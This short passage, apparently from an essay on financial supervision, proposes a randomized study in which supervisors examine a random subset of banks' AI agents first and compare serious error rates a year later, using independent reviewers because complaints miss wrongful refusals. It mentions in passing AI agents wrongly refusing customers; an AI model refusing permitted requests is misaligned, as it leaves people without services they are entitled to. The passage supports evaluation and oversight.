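Supervisors could run a similar experiment on AI agents. If they lacked the staff to examine every bank's agent at once, they could choose at random which to examine first, then compare the rate of serious errors in that group with the rate in the rest a year later. Independent reviewers would have to score a sample of decisions from both groups by the same rules, because complaints would miss most wrongful refusals.
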